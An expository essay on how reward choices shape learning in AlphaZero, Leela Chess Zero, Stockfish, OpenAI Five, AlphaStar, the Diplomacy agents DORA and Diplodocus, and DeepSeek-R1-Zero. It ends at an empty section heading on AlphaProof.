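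In several of its games, AlphaZero gave up material for an advantage that took many moves to pay off. One example, from the 2017 match, lasted 117 moves. AlphaZero had White and offered a pawn on move 7. By move 15 it was two pawns behind, and on move 23 a black knight attacked both its queen and a rook. AlphaZero moved the queen deep into Black's position and let the knight take the rook. After a few more captures, on move 26, these pieces remained:

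| | White (AlphaZero) | Black (Stockfish) |
|---|---|---|
| Queens | 1 | 1 |
| Rooks | 1 | 2 |
| Bishops | 2 | 1 |
| Knights | 0 | 1 |
| Pawns | 5 | 6 |
| Points | 25 | 31 |

White was six points behind. Under Shannon's formula, where an extra legal move is worth 0.1 points, White would have needed 60 more legal moves than Black to make up the difference.

But three of Black's pieces, worth 17 of its 31 points, were doing nothing. The queen stood in a corner beside its own king and pawns, and after Black's next move it had only one safe square. One rook and one knight had not yet moved. White won a rook for a bishop on move 29, and on move 33 its queen captured the rook that had never moved. This put White ahead on points for the first time in the game. White exchanged queens two moves later and slowly won the ending.

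AlphaZero received no penalty for the 24 moves it spent behind in material, and no reward for winning the material back. Its search only had to find that White's chances were good. Searching from move 7 to move 33 would have meant looking more than 50 half-moves ahead, so the early decisions must have depended on the network's evaluation of positions where White was still behind. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues take such sacrifices as a sign that AlphaZero's evaluation depends more on context than the rules in earlier programs did. That seems reasonable, although a win does not prove that every sacrifice in it was sound, and DeepMind chose which games to publish.

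### Material as something learned

AlphaZero did learn to value material. McGrath and colleagues trained the program again, for a million steps, and examined the network at many points along the way. To find out how much it valued each kind of piece, they fitted a simple formula to its estimates:

v ≈ tanh(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₅d₅ + b).

Here d₁ to d₅ are the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens that the player to move has, minus the opponent's. The researchers chose the weights w and the constant b to match the network's value v as closely as possible. The function tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. If b were 0, a pawn had a weight of 0.1 and a queen had a weight of 0.9, an extra pawn would give a value of 0.10, an extra queen 0.72, and two extra queens 0.95. The second queen adds less than the first because the game is already nearly won, whereas in a material count both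 add the same amount.

The piece weights were meaningless at the start of training, but after 128,000 steps they had settled near the values in chess books. The researchers then fitted a similar formula to six broader quantities from Stockfish 8's evaluation, including material, mobility and king safety. Material began to matter after about 16,000 steps, and the network learned most of its importance between steps 10,000 and 30,000, in the first 3% of training. King safety, threats and mobility became important from about 32,000 steps. Recognisable opening play developed between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, once the network had learned rough piece values.

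Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, reached similar conclusions before seeing these measurements. He studied samples of 100 games between versions from different stages of training. The version from step 16,000 evaluated material only crudely and lost games through bad exchanges, while the version from step 32,000 evaluated it soundly. The version from step 64,000 was better at judging king safety, and the step 32,000 version sometimes underestimated its long-term sacrifices. By step 128,000 the program judged more reliably which attacks would work, so it sometimes accepted the material that the earlier version offered, defended, and won.

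DeepMind also estimated piece values from the results of AlphaZero's games. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020) gives these figures for ordinary chess, with a pawn set to 1:

| | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| From AlphaZero's games | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |

The paper warns against treating its piece values as a standard, because AlphaZero's games differ from human ones. The values are averages over many positions, and the network's evaluation of a single position can be very different. By these values, White was 6.35 points behind on move 26 of the game above, slightly more than by the traditional count, but AlphaZero still played that way.

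McGrath and colleagues also looked for human concepts inside the network. Using positions from human games, they trained probes, which are simple linear formulas that calculate a concept from the activity in one layer. After 64,000 steps of AlphaZero's training, a probe on a middle layer could account for more than three quarters of the variation in Stockfish 8's total score. In the 12 positions where the probe's score for White was furthest above Stockfish's, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange. Stockfish's evaluation function does not have to account for such captures, because its quiescence search plays them out. AlphaZero has no quiescence search, so its network has to account for them.

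A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the concept, because the probe may have detected something else that usually accompanies material or king safety. To show that the network relies on a concept, researchers would have to change the corresponding activity and observe the effect on its moves. McGrath and colleagues caution that such a change could produce nonsense in later layers. Kramnik's observations are useful partly because he judged the program's moves directly.

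### Leela Chess Zero and won positions

DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers reproduced it as an open-source program called Leela Chess Zero. They donated computer time to play the training games, and by 2020 their program had passed AlphaZero's published strength.

Leela's games also drew attention to the aimless play in won positions that a win-loss-only reward allows. The 50-move rule limits this, but a player can shuffle pieces for 49 moves and then push a pawn. AlphaZero's matches partly hid the problem, because in 2017 Stockfish resigned after being at least nine pawns behind for ten consecutive moves. In the TalkChess forum discussion *Leela and the curse of not finishing a won match*, one contributor mentions setups in which Leela started the game and Stockfish took over at a chosen point to finish it.

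Leela's developers addressed this within the program by adding an output, the moves left head, that predicts how many half-moves remain in the game (Haque, 2021). This prediction is an auxiliary target, like KataGo's prediction of who will own each point. Leela's search can use it to prefer shorter wins and longer losses, but gives it only a small influence, so a better chance of winning normally counts for more than a quicker win. Schmidt and colleagues had shortened games by reducing the reward for late wins, which changes what the program learns to maximise, but Leela's network still learns its main estimate from wins, draws and losses.

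Another output gives separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss. These distinguish a dead draw from a position that either side might win, both of which could have an expected result of 0.

### How Stockfish gave up its handcrafted evaluation

Handwritten evaluations remained competitive for a time after the matches of 2017 and 2018. Stockfish's developers kept improving theirs, and for about two years Stockfish and Leela were close to equal. Leela won the TCEC title in 2019. In spring 2020 it beat Stockfish by 106 points to 94 in a Chess.com final, as Doggers reports in *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship*. A few months later, Stockfish, still using a handwritten evaluation, beat Leela in the TCEC final.

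On August 6, 2020, the Stockfish developers added a neural network to the program, at first alongside the old evaluation. Its design, NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), came from computer shogi. The first layer adds together a list of numbers for each piece on its square. Most moves affect only one or two pieces, so the program can adjust the previous total instead of recalculating it. This lets an ordinary processor evaluate positions fast enough for alpha-beta search, which had been too slow with the networks that Thrun and Lai used.

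In the 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues suggested that Monte Carlo tree search suits neural networks because it averages out their errors. Suppose White can reach ten positions that are all truly equal, and a network scores nine of them correctly at 0 and the tenth at +0.9. An even average of the scores is +0.09, but minimax, which alpha-beta search uses, picks the highest score and returns +0.9. The reasoning is sound, but alpha-beta search still works with a neural network in Stockfish, which searches so many positions that it can often correct a mistaken score by looking further.

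Stockfish's network also learned from Leela. According to the Chessprogramming Wiki, Leela's team supplied billions of training positions for Stockfish 14 in 2021, and Stockfish 16 continued to use Leela's data. In version 16.1, released in 2024, the Stockfish developers removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. To save time, they added a second, smaller network for easily decided positions, and the program chose between the two networks by counting material.

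For Stockfish 18, released in 2026, the developers trained the network on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela. For Stockfish 19, released later that year, they used hundreds of billions of positions scored by a strong Leela network and retired Stockfish's smaller network. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, now evaluates positions using training data that comes largely from Leela, which learned from the results of its own games.

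People still contribute knowledge of chess to Stockfish. Version 18 tells the network which pieces are under threat, and version 19 adds features for pairs of pawns. As with TD-Gammon's expert features, training determines how the network weighs these inputs. Stockfish also still uses the kind of search that chess programmers developed over decades, although its developers have refined it heavily.

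### The engine championships since 2018

Stockfish has won every TCEC season since the 18th, usually with Leela as runner-up. The table lists some of their finals, using results from Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Dates | Stockfish's evaluation | Stockfish–Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | November 2018 – February 2019 | Handcrafted | 50.5–49.5 |
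| 18 | May – July 2020 | Handcrafted | 53.5–46.5 |
| 19 | August – October 2020 | Neural and handcrafted | 54.5–45.5 |
| 27 | October 2024 – January 2025 | Neural | 58.5–41.5 |
| 28 | June – September 2025 | Neural | 57.5–42.5 |

In Season 29, from January to April 2026, Leela did not reach the final. Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59 points to 41, with 41 wins, 36 draws and 23 losses. Stockfish had also beaten Leela in the TCEC Cup final that January, with 7 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. But Leela has won some recent events. It finished TCEC Swiss 7 a point ahead of Stockfish 17, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins TCEC Swiss 7*.

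Stockfish's network learned from Leela's evaluations, so its lead is not evidence against rewarding only the result. The lead does weaken a popular reading of AlphaZero's victory, that a program that learns everything from self-play will beat a carefully engineered one. Stockfish, the strongest engine, combines learned evaluation with a search that relies heavily on human engineering. It is hard to tell from tournaments how much each part contributes, because the engines differ in their networks, searches and use of hardware.

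### The missing experiment

A fair test of the reward would be to train two versions of the same chess program, one learning from the final result and the other from points for captures, and then play them against each other. Both would have the same network, search, amount of computation and number of games. No published experiment of this kind seems to exist. We can predict from theory that the program rewarded for captures would sometimes choose material over checkmate, but not how often it would lose a game as a result, or whether it would be stronger early in training.

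*Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) compares two rewards for training language models on chess positions. The first is 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The second is a separate network's estimate of the chance of winning after the chosen move, so a good second-best move still gets some reward. Both rewards grade single moves, and neither depends on captures or the result of a game the model has played.

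In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) used two games that are simpler than chess and that a computer can solve exactly. They trained an ordinary AlphaZero program on game results, and a second program that also had an auxiliary target pushing the network's move probabilities towards a perfect solver's best moves. Both programs used the same search and the same reward for winning.

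The two games were Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a grid along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left corner loses. Kong and colleagues played 60 full games with each program in each setting and checked the moves that the solver could grade.

| Game | Correct moves, results only | Correct moves, with solver's moves | Games without a mistake, with solver's moves |
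|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 95% | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 100% | 60 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 0 of 60 |

The program that learned only from results never played a whole game without a mistake in these settings. It did play perfectly in sample games of Chomp on square boards, where the first player can win with a simple mirroring strategy. On the rectangular boards, it usually found the right moves only near the end, when few squares were left. Even the program with the solver's help chose correctly in only 29 of 35 randomly generated positions on the 10×11 board, though it made no mistakes in its own games there.

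Some of the errors in Connect Four may not be errors under a win-loss-only reward, because the solver ranks quick wins above slow ones. But the ordinary program also turned winning positions into draws and losses, and the Chomp solver does not rank wins by speed. The reward specified the right goal in both games, but the program still failed to learn perfect play from it. The solver's moves helped because they gave the network better information about how to win, without changing what counted as winning.

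## Adding to the result in Dota 2, StarCraft II and Diplomacy

OpenAI has used the video game Dota 2 to run a version of the experiment that is missing for chess. It trained some agents with a reward that included points for useful events during the game, and others with a reward that depended only on the result.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Weak computer-controlled units called creeps march towards the enemy base, and a player who lands the last hit on an enemy creep earns gold, which buys equipment for the hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy base. OpenAI began with a simpler version of the game, with one hero on each side, and its agent beat top professionals at this version in August 2017.

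That agent's reward included points for kills and last hits. Irpan (2017) guessed this when the agent appeared, in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot*, because he thought learning from wins and losses alone was barely possible.

OpenAI (2018) later reported that an agent trained with a win-loss-only reward learned about ten times more slowly, and that its progress partly stalled in the middle of training. Using 4,500 processor cores and 16 K80 graphics processors, it reached 70 on TrueSkill, a rating scale similar to Elo. OpenAI describes this as the level of semi-professional players. Its best one-against-one agent, trained with the extra rewards, was rated 90. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) uses a TrueSkill scale on which a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. If the earlier ratings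 used the same scale, the agent rated 90 would win about 97% of games against the one rated 70.

A single successful run refutes the idea that such learning is practically impossible, but it gives only a rough idea of how much a win-loss-only reward hinders learning. Another run might have stalled for longer, or not at all. The agent rated 90 was also the best OpenAI had built, and it differed from the win-loss-only agent in more than its reward. According to OpenAI's *More on Dota 2*, its best agent had improved through new features, better algorithms and larger scale. It is also unclear whether 70 was the win-loss-only agent's limit or just its level when the run ended.

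Some of the extra rewards may have been unnecessary. OpenAI had given its one-against-one agent a reward for creep blocking, or standing in front of friendly creeps to slow them down. A later agent for two-against-two games learned to block creeps without the reward, after a team member left it training while he was on holiday.

### Twenty thousand decisions in a game

A full game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing it, acts on every fourth frame and so makes about 20,000 decisions per game. Berner and colleagues put a typical game of chess at 80 moves and one of Go at 150. The result of one Dota 2 game therefore has to guide about 250 times as many decisions as in chess, and most of them, such as a step in one direction, matter little on their own. Unlike AlphaZero, OpenAI Five has no search results to learn from, so it has to learn which decisions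 are good from the rewards and its own estimates of value.

Discounting makes a late reward even harder to use. Berner and colleagues describe the discount factor γ by a horizon, H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the 0.133 seconds of game time between decisions. A horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993. Over 20,000 decisions, this shrinks the reward for winning to less than a millionth of its size, so at the start of a game, winning adds almost nothing to the discounted reward the agent is trained to maximize. With a horizon of one hour, the reward keeps almost half its size, but the agent then has to learn which of thousands of earlier actions contributed to the win.

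### OpenAI Five's reward

OpenAI Five beat OG, the Dota 2 world champions, by two games to none in April 2019. It played a restricted version of the game with 17 of the 117 heroes, and hand-written rules controlled some of its decisions, such as which equipment to buy. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, although 3,140 of those wins were games that opponents abandoned.

Berner and colleagues wanted OpenAI Five to maximise its chance of beating professionals. To make credit assignment easier, they trained it on a reward with 21 terms, which they chose at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. These are some of the main terms.

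| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Whole team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Whole team |
| Destroying a third-tier tower | 4.5 | Whole team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | One hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | One hero |
| Dying | −1 | One hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | One hero |

The reward for killing an enemy is negative because a kill also brings a lot of gold and experience, and the developers wanted to reduce the total reward. Two of the other terms are larger than the reward for winning, which recalls the chess program that takes a queen instead of giving checkmate. But the developers multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so a barracks destroyed after 30 minutes earns 6 × 0.216 ≈ 1.3. Without this adjustment, learning would have concentrated on the later stages of the game,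 when heroes are much more powerful and collect rewards faster.

The developers also subtracted the average reward of the enemy heroes from each hero's reward. If every hero on both teams collects 1,000 gold, each earns a reward of 6 and loses 6 to the subtraction, for a total of zero. Without the subtraction, two copies of the agent could both have scored well by gathering gold and avoiding a decisive fight. OpenAI says it wanted to keep the agents from finding such positive-sum situations, in which both teams gain.

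A setting called team spirit, τ, determined how far the heroes shared their rewards. If a hero earns ρ and the average for its team is ρ̄, the hero receives

r = (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns a reward of 1 and its four teammates earn nothing. With τ = 0.3, that hero receives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 and each teammate receives 0.06. With τ = 1, all five receive 0.2. The developers ultimately wanted τ = 1, because a hero should act for the good of the team. But early in training, sharing rewards gives heroes credit for things they had no part in, which makes it harder for them to learn to fight. In tests of early training, agents with τ = 0 were the fastest to reach low ratings, but those with τ = 0.5 were the fastest to reach ratings of 150 and 175. The developers therefore raised τ during training.

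### Where the reward and winning came apart

Berner and colleagues modelled their reward loosely on potential-based shaping but note that its guarantees do not apply. For example, a hero keeps the reward for gaining gold even after spending or losing the gold, so the added rewards do not cancel out over a game. The policy that earns the most reward may therefore not be the one that wins most often.

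The developers found one sign of such a gap by accident. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the network's learned numbers to zero, and the altered network won about 55% of its games against the original. Berner and colleagues believe training had missed this improvement because it left the shaped reward about the same.

At another stage, the heroes tended to move as a group along one of the map's three lanes. This brought more reward in the short term but less in the long term, because they lost the resources of the other lanes. The developers therefore assigned heroes to lanes at random and subtracted 0.15 from the reward for each second that a hero spent in the wrong one. When they later tested this penalty, they found that it had helped very little. OpenAI also found a bug that had been giving heroes a large negative reward for reaching level 25, though the version with this bug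 had still beaten amateur teams.

### The same test with five heroes

Berner and colleagues also trained the five-hero agent with a win-loss-only reward in a small experiment. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to one hour and left the other settings unchanged. The agent reached a TrueSkill rating of 155, compared with about 100 for a program of hand-written rules and 254 for the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG. It needed far more games than an agent with the shaped reward to reach the same level.

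The win-loss-only agent played the early game less well, but it had learned to coordinate its heroes in fights near the end. One would expect this if the agent first learns the value of situations close to the result and then works backwards. Tesauro's backgammon network was instead weak in the final race, so distance from the reward seems to have mattered more in Dota 2. The experiment was small, so it does not show how strong the agent would have become with the ten months of training that OpenAI Five had.

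### What AlphaStar learned from people

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which two players gather resources, build bases and armies, and try to destroy all of each other's buildings. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, with about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a win-loss-only reward. They did not discount it, because they wanted it to reflect the true goal of winning.

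AlphaStar's developers did not expect it to discover good play from the win-loss reward alone. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so it will learn to stop building them. To discover that aircraft can be useful, it would have to carry out a precise sequence of thousands of steps by chance.

AlphaStar therefore began by imitating human players. Its network learned to predict their actions from 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%, and then from 16,000 games won by much stronger players. This training alone made it better than 84% of ranked human players. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised AlphaStar whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network.

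AlphaStar also received pseudo-rewards for following plans taken from human games. Each plan listed the first 20 units and buildings a player made, along with everything that appeared during the game. AlphaStar received more pseudo-reward the more closely it followed the plan. Each kind of pseudo-reward was active only a quarter of the time, and AlphaStar was free to choose its own strategy in the final matches against people. Its main reward followed Sutton and Barto's maxim, but the pseudo-rewards and the penalty guided how it played.

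Vinyals and colleagues tested these additions on one map, with one of the game's three races and limited training.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1020 |
| The same, with the penalty for leaving human play | 1400 |
| The same, with human plans and pseudo-rewards | 1540 |

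On this scale, a program that never acts has a rating of 0 and the weakest opponent built into the game has 418. The agent that learned only from its own wins and losses would therefore lose about four in five games to that opponent. AlphaZero had needed no human games, and a much longer run might have helped this agent too. Starting from human play raised the rating by only 84 points, but it rose further when the researchers also kept the agent close to human play throughout training.

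### A league of opponents

AlphaStar also added a wider range of opponents, which did not change the reward for winning. In StarCraft II, strategy A may beat B, B may beat C, and C may beat A. An agent that trains only against its latest version can cycle through such strategies indefinitely. In the simplified tests, plain self-play reached an Elo of 1519, almost as high as the 1540 of a method that also used past opponents. But the self-play agent's worst win rate against any of its earlier versions averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the mixed method.

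Vinyals and colleagues therefore trained twelve agents together in a group they called a league, and regularly saved copies of them as opponents. Three main agents, one for each race, learned to beat the whole league and played more often against the opponents they were least likely to beat. If x is an agent's chance of beating an opponent, the program chose that opponent with a weight of (1 − x)^p, where p is a positive constant. With p = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one that it beats nine times in ten gets 0.01.

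The other nine agents, called exploiters, searched for weaknesses. Some played only against the main agents, while others looked for strategies that would defeat every agent in the league. Adding the first kind raised the main agents' Elo from 1540 to 1693, and adding the second raised it to 1824. After 44 days of training, the full version of AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players.

OpenAI Five and AlphaStar both needed human knowledge to learn in a practical amount of time. OpenAI supplied it through rewards for gold, towers and kills, and DeepMind mainly through recorded games.

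### More recent programs for Generals.io

*Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) compares self-play with and without reward shaping in Generals.io, a simpler strategy game in which players build armies on a partly hidden map and try to capture the enemy general. The agent first imitated human players and then trained by self-play. With potential-based shaping, it won 71.9% of 2,000 games against a version trained without it. The unshaped agent soon settled on constant attacks, which experienced players could repel, while the shaped agent built up a material advantage and took fewer risks. Since such shaping should not change which policy is best, the improvement probably came from better learning and not from a different goal.

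The complete agent won 54.8% of 529 games against Human.exe, the strongest earlier program. A newer agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), won 946 of its 1,147 games on the public ladder. It also won 189 games to 67 against the player the community regards as the best ever. These results show that the agent is strong, but only a comparison like the 2025 one can separate the effect of its reward from that of its other methods.

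### Why self-play is safe with two players

Chess, Go and StarCraft II are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) argues that Dota 2 is equivalent to one, because teammates share all their information and can act as a single player.

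In these games, a strategy from a Nash equilibrium is safe against any opponent. Suppose both players average 0 at the equilibrium. By definition, the opponent cannot raise their average by changing strategy alone, so the first player's average cannot fall below 0. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses each option a third of the time will break even on average against anyone. A program that reaches an equilibrium through self-play is therefore prepared for human opponents even if it has never played one.

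This argument fails with three players, even when their scores add up to zero. Suppose A and B can attack C from the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if they choose the same direction.

| Choices of A and B | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Different directions | −1 | −1 | +2 |

If A and B both attack from the north, neither gains by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. Attacking together from the south is another. But if A learned to play with partners who always choose north and then meets a B who always chooses south, both lose every time because their strategies belong to different equilibria.

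### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. A player wins by controlling 18 of them. All players write down their orders and reveal them at the same time. One player's units can support another's attack, but in the no-press version players cannot talk, so they can cooperate only through their moves. In a draw, a common scoring system gives each player a share proportional to the square of their centre count. Three survivors with 14, 12 and 8 centres would receive about 49%, 36% and 16%.

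In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human games. Its reward came from the game's own scoring, with no shaping. They first used a two-player version, France against Austria, in which a player often has an enormous number of possible actions, too many to search exhaustively. DORA reached a superhuman level in this version, scoring 78% over 26 games against top human players after an adjustment for luck.

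DORA's strategy was still some way from an equilibrium. Bakhtin and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won 90.5% of its games against DORA. KataGo had a similar weakness against specialised opponents.

They then trained DORA for the seven-player game. In each test, one agent played against six copies of another, so the single agent would score 14.3% if the two were equally strong. SearchBot is an earlier program trained on human games.

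| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| Agent that started from human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that started from human games | DORA | 3.2% |

DORA did well among copies of itself but scored below average among programs that played more like people. Two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points were also incompatible. When they exchanged places, the single agent scored 3.2%. Bakhtin and colleagues take this as evidence that self-play can settle into different, incompatible equilibria, like the attacks from the north and the south.

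### Staying close to human play

For their next agent, Diplodocus, the researchers used human games to predict how other players would behave. During self-play, each player maximised

u(π) − λ · D(π, τ).

Here u is the expected score of the policy π, and D measures how far π is from τ, a policy trained to imitate people. (This τ is unrelated to team spirit.) The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose people choose order A 90% of the time and order B 10%, while A has an expected score of 0.20 and B has 0.25. With λ = 0.1, a player chooses A about 85% of the time. With λ = 0.01, B's higher score matters more, and the player chooses A only about 6% of the time.

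Diplodocus learned to do well among a simulated mixture of such players. In actual games it mostly used a very small λ for its own moves, so it could depart from human habits when this improved its score. AlphaStar's penalty for departing from human play had mainly helped it explore, but the penalty in Diplodocus also gave it a realistic model of its partners and opponents.

Bakhtin and colleagues tested several agents with 62 people in 200 games, each played by one agent and six people. Diplodocus-High had an average score of 27% and ranked first among the 43 participants who played at least five games. Another version of Diplodocus ranked third. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd. The margins of error were too wide to prove that Diplodocus was better than the best people, but its lead over DORA was about 2.8 standard errors.

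As in StarCraft II, starting from human games was not enough. Among a varied group of other programs, Diplodocus-High scored 28%. An agent that started with human play but trained without the penalty scored 15%, close to DORA's 13%. Both unpenalised agents drifted away from human play as they trained.

The final score was a correct reward for all these agents, but in a seven-player game like Diplomacy, the best strategy depends on how the other players play. DORA had learned the best strategy for playing with copies of itself, which play differently from people.

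Self-play does not always fail in such settings. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it has worked well in six-player poker, where players have less need to cooperate. OpenAI also found that OpenAI Five, which had trained only with copies of itself, could play alongside human teammates without the special training its developers had expected it to need. The human players reported feeling supported by the program, but their reports do not show whether a mixed team won as often as five copies of OpenAI Five would have.

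## Language models rewarded for correct answers in mathematics and code

A language model solving a mathematics problem has no opponent, but developers can reward it in much the same way that DeepMind rewarded AlphaZero. The model writes an answer and receives 1 if a checker finds it correct and 0 if not, with no reward for the intermediate steps. The checker may be a few lines of code that compare a number with the known solution, or a set of tests for a program the model has written. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *CPMobius* (2026) credits it with much of the recent progress in language models' reasoning.

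A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probability it gives to each possible next token. An answer to a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens, about as many as the decisions OpenAI Five makes in a game of Dota 2. Training has to adjust all of these token choices using a single reward for whether the answer is correct.

### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

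The Chinese company DeepSeek described a model trained this way, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a network with 671 billion weights that had learned to predict the next token in 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Developers usually train such a model to imitate worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped that stage because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

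At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. It was instructed to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its final answer between another. The checker compared final answers in mathematics with a reference solution and ran the model's code on test cases in programming. The model also received a format reward for using the markers correctly, with the same weight as the reward for correctness.

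The training program then compared the 16 answers to each question with one another. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards).

Suppose all 16 answers use the markers properly and four are correct. The format reward is the same for every answer, so it cancels. The rewards for correctness have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. A correct answer has a larger effect when it is rare. If only one of the 16 is correct, its advantage is +3.87.

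The method, group relative policy optimization, also keeps the model from changing too quickly. It limits the effect of any single update and penalises the model for moving away from a reference copy of itself, which the researchers replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The method gives every part of an answer the same credit, so training on a correct solution also reinforces any false start that the model later abandoned. An older method uses a second network to estimate the value of each partial answer, much as AlphaZero estimates the value of each position. DeepSeek's researchers left this network out because it would have been about as large as the model itself, and because they thought estimating these values was too hard. A model that reasons at length may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial answer is a poor guide to whether the final answer will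 be correct.

Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million answers, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the human average. AIME is a high-school competition in which every answer is a number. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the model's score to 86.7%. On the hardest problems in another collection, MATH, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90% during training.

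The answers also became longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work. Presumably answers that included checks were more often correct, just as positions with an extra queen were more often won in AlphaZero's games. But the researchers also influenced the length by doubling the limit on an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, when both the score and the typical length jumped. The word "wait" became much more frequent at around the same time.

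### What the base model already knew

AlphaZero started from random weights. A language model that did the same would produce unrelated tokens and almost never earn a reward, so DeepSeek-R1-Zero depended on its pretraining. DeepSeek's researchers say the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so DeepSeek's model may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

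A model's score can rise after this kind of training even if correct rewards didn't cause the improvement. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward methods, cites a finding that random or incorrect rewards can work as well as correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math. The finding may not apply to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, but it is a reason to compare any such result with a training run that uses random rewards.

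The model might also have seen some of the test questions. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test, including about six million in mathematics, but it acknowledges that this does not catch paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad is more reassuring, because the competition took place after the base model's data ended in July 2024.

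### Mixed languages

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning, which made its reasoning hard to read. This did not affect its reward as long as the final answer was correct. Similarly, AlphaZero's aimless moves in won positions did not affect its reward as long as it still won.

For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the researchers added a language-consistency reward, equal to the proportion of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. When they tested this on a smaller model, the language stayed consistent, whereas without the reward the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. Mathematics scores were about the same with the reward, and coding scores were slightly lower.

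One would expect a small loss, because the extra reward changes the objective. Suppose one policy answers 85% of questions correctly with 90% of its words in the right language, and another answers 80% correctly with all of its words in the right language. Leaving out the format reward, the first policy's average reward is 0.85 + 0.90 = 1.75 and the second's is 0.80 + 1.00 = 1.80. Training would favour the second policy, although it gets more answers wrong. KataGo's score bonus involves the same kind of trade-off.

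It is debatable whether the language reward goes against Sutton and Barto's maxim. If the developers want only correct answers, the language reward specifies how the model should reach them. If people will read the reasoning, readability is part of what the developers want, and the first reward was incomplete.

DeepSeek-R1 also learned from examples of clear, conversational reasoning before reinforcement learning began, and its training later covered a much wider range of tasks. The middle column below shows an early version that had learned only from the first few thousand examples.

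| Test | R1-Zero | Early R1, examples only | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 79.8% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1444 | 1534 | 2029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 83.3% |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 24.7% | 50.1% | 87.6% |

The reward for correct answers brought R1-Zero close to the final model's score in mathematics. It improved responses to open-ended requests much less, and later training made a large difference there.

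### AlphaProof and the rules of mathematics

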